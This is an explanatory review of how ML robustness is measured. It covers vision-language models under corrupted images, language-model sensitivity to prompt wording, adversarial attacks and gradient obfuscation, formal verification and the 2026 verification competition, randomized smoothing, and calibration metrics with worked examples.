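Newer models that combine vision and language still do much worse on some kinds of corrupted images. Saxena and colleagues ran their main comparison on nine models with freely available weights and 4 to 30 billion parameters. Most mild corruptions lowered each model's MMBench score by a point or less, but the worst setting lowered it by 26 to 34 points. The largest drops came from strong upsampling, which enlarges a low-resolution picture, and elastic distortion, which stretches small regions. Model size did not reliably predict robustness. The 4- and 30-billion-parameter Qwen models each failed severely on 3.8% of settings, while a 14-billion-parameter InternVL model did so on 9.0%.

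How bad a picture looks to a person was also a poor guide to how much the models' scores fell. A strong reduction in brightness lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, but mild glass blur, which imitates looking through frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1. Saxena and colleagues suggest that this is because the models cut pictures into small patches and glass blur disrupts the structure within each patch, but they did not test this explanation.

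Some of the measured losses may come from the test rather than the models. Turning the pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points and inverting their colours lowered them by 10.1, but the researchers kept the original answer key. If a question asks what is at the top of the picture or what colour a car is, the right answer changes with the picture. The MMMU-Pro results are also less precise, because a score of 35% on the 532 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points.

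In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models under 19 corruptions and found that mild ones sometimes raised accuracy while making the probabilities across the answer options less trustworthy. They had chosen questions on which corruption changes the prediction, so the result doesn't show how common this is. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of everyday edit, including JPEG compression and contrast adjustment, to the inputs of six OpenAI and Meta models that turn pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to use. The edits changed the numbers and lowered the accuracy of classifiers that relied on them.

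### Sensitivity to the wording of a prompt

For language models, the most studied ordinary change is a different wording of the same request. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews early results, including a gap of up to 76 accuracy points that Sclar and colleagues found between prompts differing only in details such as spacing and capital letters. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with over 6.5 million instances, and found that paraphrasing also changed which model performed best.

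Faulty scoring caused part of this. Many evaluations count a correct answer as wrong if it isn't in a fixed format. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and compared this rigid scoring with scoring by another language model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the small model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points between templates. When a language model scored the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

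Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. That holds for average scores, but less so for individual questions. In their own study, human markers judged the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompt templates. The answers were all correct or all incorrect for only 73% of the questions, and for only 52% of the hard science questions from GPQA Diamond.

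Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *Same Question, Different Answers*, using 13 models and four benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that stayed too close to the original or failed two automatic checks of meaning. They also turned off random sampling so that it could not explain a changed answer. The table gives percentages for GPT-4.1, the strongest model overall. The possible outcomes are correct and incorrect, plus declining to answer on the two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA.

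| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions with more than one outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 29.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 21.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 15.1 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 7.7 |

Rewording the questions in SimpleQA changed average accuracy by less than a point, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Yet for almost three questions in ten, whether the model answered correctly depended on the wording. Faghih and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the share of questions a model gets right under every wording. This is closer to what a user needs, but the share can fall but never rise as testers add paraphrases, so two results are comparable only if they use the same number of paraphrases.

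The drop of about 4 points on the two mathematics benchmarks is harder to interpret because faulty paraphrases could have caused some of it. Human annotators agreed that 92 to 98% of a sample of paraphrases had exactly the same meaning as the original questions. The models could also have scored higher on the original wording because they had memorized it. Stricter checks of the paraphrases did not change the paper's conclusions, and a few bad paraphrases are unlikely to explain the much larger instability on the factual questions.

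A developer can't eliminate sensitivity to wording by finding one best prompt, because a phrasing that helps on one question can hurt on another. Sadrieh tested four models and attributed 54% of the variation in results on individual examples to this interaction between wording and example. Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal the sensitivity. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to pick 20 genes from the same data, and some gave nearly the same list on every run but a very different one after a small change in wording.

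Larger models tend to be more stable. In Faghih and colleagues' tests of six Qwen 3 models, both size and written step-by-step reasoning reduced the instability, though neither removed it. But reasoning doesn't help every model. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score recorded behaviour against a written instruction, and found that reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to paraphrase but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

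Evidence on the newest models is limited. In *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of imagined alien creatures, GPT-6 Astra's mean score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 across six wordings of the request, and Claude Opus 5.5's ranged from 3.80 to 6.57. Astra scored higher under two of the wordings and Opus under four. But each new wording produced only ten responses per model, and a creative task has no single right answer that should stay the same across wordings. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable change in the average rate of a behaviour in four models across 262 paraphrased prompts. Individual decisions may still have changed, and the paper limits its claim to the rewrites tested.

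### Changes that nobody listed

A serious objection to all of these methods is that a test suite covers only the changes its designers thought of. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has no rotations, shifts of position or partly hidden objects. The benchmark's 15 types of corruption also omit the upside-down pictures that later proved so damaging to the performance of vision-language models.

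Computers can generate far more tests than people can write, but those tests may all be of one kind. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), for instance, uses a paraphrase generator to find rewordings that make GPT-5 miss questions it had answered correctly, but the generator produces only paraphrases. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, most of the benefit came from a better list of what to test, written by people, rather than from more test cases. They gave 18 practitioners, in three groups of six, two hours to test a model. The unaided group covered 3.2 capabilities on average and found 2.2 fairly serious bugs. A group with CheckList's list of capabilities covered 7.5 and found 5.5 such bugs. A third group, which also had templates and automatic word suggestions, wrote 198 cases per test instead of 5, but covered only 7.8 capabilities and found 6.2 such bugs.

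Developers can also take tests from failures in use, which include changes that no designer imagined. Microsoft was already adding examples to its sentiment classifier's benchmarks after each round of bugs that staff or customers reported, but the team still found many unknown bugs in a five-hour CheckList session. As Pan and colleagues note, incident reports reveal the causes of failures but not their rate, because they rarely record how often the system was used without trouble. Developers can therefore use these reports to decide which kinds of change to test, but not how much weight to give each one.

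A more direct check is to hold back whole kinds of change, much as developers hold back test examples. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work which found that training on one type of blur does not prepare a network for others, so training on the tested corruptions would make the score misleading. They discourage this and supply one extra corruption in each of the four categories, so a developer can tune a network on those four and keep the 15 for the test. If accuracy falls sharply on the held-back kinds, the network may also fail on changes nobody has listed. A small fall is weaker evidence that it will handle them, because the same people chose both sets of corruptions.

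## Robustness to the worst-case input: attacks and proofs

A network can cope with blur and fog on average and still fail on an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the network get it wrong. Researchers have known since 2013 that deep networks are vulnerable to such inputs.

A network *f* is robust at an input x, within a distance ε, if *f*(x′) = *f*(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. These x′ form a ball around x, and its shape depends on the measure of distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Under the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, an attacker may change each number by up to 8 of 255 steps, about 3% of the range.

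A network can be robust at a picture that it labels wrongly, so developers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test examples that the network labels correctly everywhere in the ball:

(1/*n*) Σᵢ min 1[*f*(x′) = yᵢ], with the minimum over all x′ within ε of xᵢ

The bracket is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A single bad input in the ball makes the whole example a failure, so robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy. Robust accuracy is also much harder to measure. If each number in a CIFAR-10 picture can take 17 values, the ball around that picture holds about 10^3,780 pictures, which is too many to test.

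### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack searches the ball for an input that the network gets wrong. The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works like training but adjusts the picture instead of the weights, and tries to increase the error instead of reducing it. Whenever a step takes the picture out of the ball, PGD moves it back to the nearest point inside.

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack can miss a bad input that exists. A successful attack does prove that the network is not robust on that image, since anyone can run the network on the altered version and see the wrong answer.

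The supplementary data of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) show how loose this limit can be. The researchers attacked a set of classifiers on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures, first with 100 steps of PGD and then with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. One classifier's accuracy fell from 48.4% under PGD to 42.4% under AutoAttack, which took it from 2.4 points ahead of a smaller network to 0.7 points behind.

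Some defences make bad inputs harder to find without removing them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye and colleagues, 2018) examined nine defences presented that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, whose inventors claimed they held even against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which give the attacker's program no usable direction for its next step.

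The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways this happens. A defence can include a step with no usable slope, such as rounding. It can add randomness, so that the slope differs on every run. Or it can run a network many times in a row, which makes the slope extremely small or large. Athalye and colleagues developed attacks to overcome each of these defences. Against a random defence, for instance, the attacker can average the slope over many runs.

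A real defence is hard to tell from an obfuscated one. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes the usual check, which compares white-box attacks, where the attacker can see the weights, with black-box attacks, where the attacker can't. An attacker who sees the weights can do everything that one without access can, so if the black-box attack succeeds and the white-box attack fails, the white-box attack was badly chosen. Researchers have also used a checklist of five warning signs, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some obfuscated defences don't show them, so a defence that passes the checklist may still be weak.

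AutoAttack, a response to this history, runs four attacks, some white-box and some black-box, and has no settings for the evaluator to get wrong. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced a public leaderboard of the same name, reports that AutoAttack improved on almost all of the evaluations in the defences' original papers. Because the set of attacks is fixed, developers can tune a defence to withstand those four and no others. The leaderboard's maintainers therefore also invite adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence.

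In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the leaderboard's 186 robust models. Nearly all of them owe their robustness to adversarial training, which attacks the training examples and trains the network on the altered versions. The last column of the table shows how many points of ordinary accuracy the models lose on average compared with a normally trained network of exactly the same architecture. It includes only models for which Bunzel found a score for such a network.

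| Pictures and limit | Models | Mean ordinary accuracy (%) | Mean robust accuracy (%) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 limit has an ordinary accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. AutoAttack can turn a correct answer into a wrong one on about 18% of test pictures, and a better attack might do so on more. The newest CIFAR-10 entries in Bunzel's data date from 2024, so progress on this leaderboard seems to have slowed, or researchers have moved on.

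Similarly, failing to find a prompt that makes a language model misbehave doesn't show that no such prompt exists.

### A proof by hand

Formal verification replaces the search with a mathematical proof that covers every input in the ball. A tiny network is enough to show how. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so the ball is a square around the point (0.5, 0.5). Its two hidden elements use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

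h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

y = h₂ − 4.5h₁

Suppose the network classifies an input as "yes" when y is positive. At the centre of the square, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1, so y is 1 and the classification is "yes". The task is to prove that y stays positive over the whole square.

The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the smallest and largest value that each element can take. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₂. The lowest conceivable y combines the smallest h₂ with the largest h₁:

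y ≥ 0.8 − 4.5 × 0.2 = −0.1

This result neither proves that y is always positive nor reveals a bad input. h₂ is 0.8 only when both inputs are 0.4, and h₁ is 0.2 only when x₁ is 0.6. No input can produce both values, but interval bounds treat h₁ and h₂ as if they were independent.

The proof succeeds if one splits the square according to the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₁ is 0, and y = x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.8.
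- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂, and y = (x₁ + x₂) − 4.5(x₁ − x₂) = 5.5x₂ − 3.5x₁. This is smallest when x₂ is 0.4 and x₁ is 0.6, which gives 2.2 − 2.1 = 0.1.

Every input in the square falls under one of the two cases, so y is at least 0.1 everywhere and the answer is always "yes". The bound is exact, because the input (0.6, 0.4) gives y = 0.1.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Verification programs automate both parts of this argument. Bound propagation carries limits on the possible values from layer to layer, as the interval calculation did. Most modern tools carry linear formulas instead of plain numbers, so they don't forget that two elements depend on the same inputs. In the example, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and over that range the ReLU curve never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints:

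h₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1

Substituting this into the formula for y gives y ≥ 3.25x₂ − 1.25x₁ − 0.45, which is at least 1.3 − 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.1. The linear bound therefore proves the property without any split.

The bounds are not always this tight. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses a network with the same two hidden units, but its output is their sum and its inputs run from 0 to 1. The paper's linear approximation bounds the output between 0 and 3, although the true maximum is 2. Each ReLU whose input can be positive or negative adds some of this error, and later layers can magnify it.

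When the bounds are too loose, the program branches. It picks an element whose input can be positive or negative, creates one case for each sign, and calculates new bounds for both. Within each case that element is exactly linear, so its approximation error disappears. The program discards the cases where the bounds prove the property and splits the rest again. It usually also runs an attack, because finding one bad input would end the search. For networks with few inputs, some tools split the input region instead of splitting by the sign of each element's input.

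The search time grows because every split can double the number of cases. Twenty undecided elements can produce about a million (2²⁰) cases, and a hundred can produce more than 10³⁰. Good bounds usually eliminate most of them early. But the search takes longer with a larger ball, which leaves more elements undecided, and with a deeper network, which loosens the bounds. This is one reason some researchers try to build shorter proofs from mechanistic explanations of what a network computes.

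A verifier that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems in which each network encodes a 3-SAT logic puzzle. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values for its variables satisfies a list of conditions, and the network has a bad input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and nobody knows a method that does. The 100 puzzles in the test set had at most 100 variables each, and four tools solved all of them.

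### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark, which is a set of related instances, so that the best tool gets 100.

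Often nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it.

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven for the year before. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track (93.8%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

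The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 24 benchmarks in that track.

| Benchmark | Weights and other parameters | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
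| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ImageNet pictures (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 93.8% figure depends heavily on the mix of instances. The sentence benchmark supplies almost a third of them, all on very small networks, and without it the figure falls to 90.9%. Many instances were easy: SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs one attack and one round of bound propagation, settled 46% of the total. Other benchmarks are harder than typical use because their designers removed the easy cases. The vision transformer benchmark, for example, leaves out every picture on which an attack or a quick proof had succeeded. The competition compares tools fairly well, but its scores therefore don't estimate how often verification would succeed on a developer's own network.

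The difficulty of verification depends on more than a network's size. α,β-CROWN handled the largest network, which has 138 million parameters, without difficulty, but some of that network's 18 properties let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters, yet 77 of their instances remained unsettled. They contain more complicated functions than ReLU, and their property lets every colour value change by 1/255.

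Verification tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count 955 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for one unfinished tool, 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. These counts combine false proofs with faulty counterexamples, which are less dangerous because anyone can check them. A false proof is hard to detect if no other tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200 vision transformer instances, 77 more than the winner. Those proofs may be correct, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the vision transformer benchmark's designers warn that their benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers.

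The SoundnessBench benchmark addresses this problem by hiding bad inputs that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. NeuralSAT incurred eight penalties on it, and α,β-CROWN incurred its only penalty there. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### How much proofs cost in accuracy

Proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. The competition report includes these lower bounds, often called certified accuracy, for six networks trained to make proofs easier. The tester gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

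On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 2/255, one network had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5%, and the tool proved that 66.0% of the images were robustly correct. It ran out of time on another 6.6%, so the true robust accuracy lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. For a wider version of the network, the tool proved 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%, so the true figure lies between 60.3% and 74.6%. Because these ranges overlap, the results don't show which network is more robust.

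With the larger limit of 8/255, the better of two such networks had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%, far below the leaderboard's best figures of 93.6% and 75.28%. Unfinished proofs explain little of the gap, because the tool ran out of time on only 1.3% of the pictures. Most of the gap must come from differences between the networks or from attacks that missed bad inputs on the leaderboard. The much lower ordinary accuracy suggests that the networks account for a good part of it. A developer who wants proof at this distance currently has to accept a much less accurate network.

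### Real numbers and floating point

Many verification methods assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers. But computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network performs millions of such operations, and different processors may perform them in different orders.

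A proof can therefore be valid for the network as a mathematical function but not for the program that a customer runs. The risk depends on how far the proven minimum is above zero. In the hand-worked example, y never falls below 0.1, and rounding errors in such a small calculation are many orders of magnitude smaller than that. If the proven minimum were 0.0000001, rounding in a large network could make the output negative.

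This problem also complicates the competition's scoring. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke an instance's rules by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove the exact property while another correctly found a counterexample to the relaxed one. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, any claimed proof counts as wrong. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but tools that claimed a proof lose none.

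The new rule makes the scoring repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network. A more thorough remedy is to include rounding errors in the bounds. PyRAT, which came third, does this on ordinary processors, according to its developers.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomized smoothing doesn't analyse a network's weights, so it can handle networks far too large for branch and bound. Cohen and colleagues (2019) developed its best-known form, and RobustBench's documentation cites their work as an example of a defence with provable guarantees. The method builds a new classifier *g* from the original network *f*. To classify a picture, *g* adds random noise to many copies of it, runs *f* on each, and returns the most common answer. The noise for each number in the picture is drawn independently from a normal distribution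 with standard deviation σ.

Let *p* be the probability that *f* gives the top answer on a noisy copy. If *p* is above one half, *g* gives the same answer for every picture within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, the same probit function used to compare test scores on shifted data. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64.

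The formula works because a small shift of the picture changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. Most copies that could arise from the original picture could also arise from the shifted one. In the worst case, whatever the network, a shift of length *d* lowers the top answer's probability to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ)

In the example, a shift of 0.32 leaves the original answer with a probability of at least 74%. This lower bound falls to one half at a shift of 0.64, and beyond that another answer could become more likely.

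A radius of 0.64 is small for a picture. If an attacker changes all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, the ℓ2 distance is about 1.74. The guarantee covers such a change only if each number moves by at most about 2.9/255. More noise would extend the radius if *p* stayed the same, but it also hides the object, so *p* tends to fall.

The guarantee is also probabilistic, because the tester has to estimate *p* from a sample of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower limit. If 900 of 1,000 copies give the top answer, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.56. Even if all 1,000 agree, the radius can't exceed about 1.23. Using 100,000 copies raises that maximum to only 1.91.

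At this confidence level, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so about ten in 10,000 could be wrong. The uncertainty comes from the sampling. If *p* is above the lower limit, the guarantee holds for every input within the radius. The guarantee applies to *g*, not to the original network, so a developer who relies on it must run the network many times for every input after deployment.

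### Whether a small ball is the right property to prove

All of these methods can prove a property that hardly matters. A ball of radius 8/255 around a test picture contains almost none of the pictures the network will receive. Two photographs of the same stop sign, taken a second apart, usually differ by more than 8/255 in some pixels. Shifting a picture of a black-and-white fence sideways by one pixel changes some values by the full 255 steps, though a viewer barely notices. Athavale and colleagues point out that proofs around chosen inputs provide only partial assurance and can miss unsafe behaviour everywhere else.

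Small balls are still useful for two reasons. If someone has a motive to deceive the network, such as getting a banned image past a filter, small deliberate changes are a threat. And a network that changes its answer after an invisible change to its input has a fault. But proofs of this kind are poor evidence of ordinary reliability. Corso and colleagues found only weak relations between robustness to attack and the other properties they measured.

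Verifiers can also check properties closer to actual use, and the competition includes several. One benchmark covers pictures that a camera could take as it moves, but only over ranges as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another feeds a digit classifier images from a second network that imitates slanted handwriting, and the verifiers check every slant within a range. These proofs apply to real handwriting only to the extent that the second network imitates it accurately.

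The sentence benchmark has a similar weakness. It represents each paraphrase of a sentence as a list of 30 numbers and uses the smallest box that contains them all. The tools try to prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. α,β-CROWN found a point with a different answer in 61% of the boxes. However, such a point may not correspond to any real sentence, and a paraphrase nobody thought of may fall outside the box.

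Proofs are most convincing when engineers can write down the whole requirement. The aircraft networks have five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two planes, and the properties to be proved cover large regions of possible encounters rather than balls around examples. In another benchmark, the tools must prove a safety condition for every permitted state of a control system with two to six variables. Nobody can write a formula for "this picture contains a pedestrian", so verifying an image classifier has to start from labelled examples.

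One proposal is global robustness, which requires that no two inputs within ε of each other get different answers. Taken literally, this is too strict, because only a network that gives every input the same answer could satisfy it. Suppose a program turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog in steps smaller than ε. If the network gives the cat and the dog different answers, its answer must change at some step, and the pictures just before and after that step violate the requirement.

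Researchers therefore limit the requirement to confident answers. Under the earlier rule, a network that is confident about one picture must give the same answer for every neighbouring picture. Athavale and colleagues found this too restrictive and proposed that two neighbours must agree only if the network is confident about both. Suppose the threshold is 90%, and the network calls one picture a cat with 95% confidence and its neighbour a dog with 55%. The pair breaks the earlier rule but not the new one. The new rule is reasonable if a person reviews the low-confidence cases. But a network can pass by rarely being confident, or by confidently giving the same wrong answer over a large region.

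Global proofs also take much more computation, because the verifier must follow two inputs through the network at once. Earlier tools could handle about 15 ReLU elements. Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, handles a layer of 500, or six layers of 50, with up to 561 inputs. That is enough for some networks in real use, including one that recognises human activities from a wearable device and one that sorts particles at CERN, but far short of an image classifier such as ResNet-50. Developers can avoid some of the computation global proofs need by using a Lipschitz-limited architecture, which restricts how fast the output can change.

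## Whether a network signals its own errors

A network that makes mistakes can still be safe to use if its confidence is low on the inputs it gets wrong, because a person can then check those cases. A classifier's confidence is usually the probability it assigns to the label it chooses. Calibration is how closely this confidence matches how often the network is right. Discrimination is how well the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A network can have either property without the other.

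### Formulas for calibration and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

P(answer is right | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1

Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so testers sort them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

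ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ/*n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ of the *n* answers fall in bin *m*.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *c*ᵢ and the outcome *a*ᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*c*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. Some researchers use a version that compares the probabilities of all the labels with the correct label, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

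AUROC measures discrimination. It is the same quantity as the AUC of the retina networks, but compares right and wrong answers instead of diseased and healthy eyes:

AUROC = P(*c*_right > *c*_wrong) + ½ P(*c*_right = *c*_wrong)

A score of 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help tell them apart.

### Two networks with 90% accuracy

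Suppose two networks each get 90% of their answers right. Network A always reports a confidence of 0.9. Network B reports 0.8 when it is right and 0.3 when it is wrong.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.045 |

Network A's confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE is 0. Network B's confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.2 on nine tenths of its answers and by 0.3 on the rest, so its ECE is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.21. The Brier scores are 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 for A and 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.045 for B.

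Suppose a person has time to check 100 of 1,000 cases. Network A's output gives no clue about which to check, so the person picks 100 at random, catches about 10 of the 100 errors and misses about 90. With network B, the person checks the 100 answers with a confidence of 0.3 and catches every error. Network B is far more useful for this task, although its calibration is worse.

Network B's advantage depends on choosing a sensible threshold for checking answers. Suppose a check costs £1 and an uncaught error costs £8. Checking is then worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds one in eight. A user who treats confidence as the probability that an answer is correct will therefore check every answer with confidence below 0.875. That means checking all of network B's answers, at a cost of £1,000, and none of network A's, whose errors will cost £800. A threshold anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8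 cuts the cost of using network B to £100, but the user needs some labelled cases to find such a threshold.

With those cases, a developer can also repair network B's calibration by replacing 0.8 with 1 and 0.3 with 0. Replacing scores cannot improve network A's discrimination, because all its answers have the same score. Poor calibration is therefore often easier to fix afterwards than poor discrimination.

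Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, describe how the Brier score combines the two properties:

Brier = uncertainty − resolution + calibration term

Because each answer is either right or wrong, uncertainty depends only on accuracy and is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both networks. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level departs from the overall accuracy, and is 0 for A and 0.09 for B. The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and is 0 for A and 0.045 for B. Network B gains more from resolution than it loses from poor calibration.

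ECE doesn't measure resolution, so a network that always reports its average accuracy gets a perfect score. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of language models that grade other models' answers, uses the Brier score as a main measure and ECE only as a secondary one. ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. Putting all of network B's answers in a single bin, with an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.9, lowers its ECE from 0.21 to 0.15. Small test sets also distort ECE. Even if a network is perfectly calibrated, its accuracy on 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 will typically differ from 80% by about 3 points by chance, and ECE counts that difference as miscalibration.

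### Temperature scaling

A classifier's last layer produces one number, or logit, for each label. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

In an ordinary network, the temperature *T* is 1. Temperature scaling changes *T* after training without changing the weights. Suppose the logits for three labels are 3, 1 and 0. Raising *T* from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities from 84%, 11% and 4% to 63%, 23% and 14%. The first label still has the highest probability, so the network's answer and accuracy stay the same.

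The developer runs the network on labelled examples it was not trained on and chooses the *T* that minimises the log loss, the average of −log(*p*) for the correct label. Guo and colleagues held out 5,000 pictures for this from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures with 100 labels. Adjusting this single number reduced the calibration error of a 110-layer ResNet from 16.53% to 1.26%.

Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested were overconfident. Once a network labels almost every training example correctly, further training can still reduce the loss by making the network more confident. In one run, the network's probabilities got worse, as measured by log loss on the test set, while its test error fell from 29% to 27%.

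Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, warn that temperature scaling can make a network overconfident when the calibration set is small. If the network gets every example in the set right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which gives every future answer total confidence. They suggest keeping the fitted temperature at 1 or above, so that scaling can reduce confidence but not increase it.

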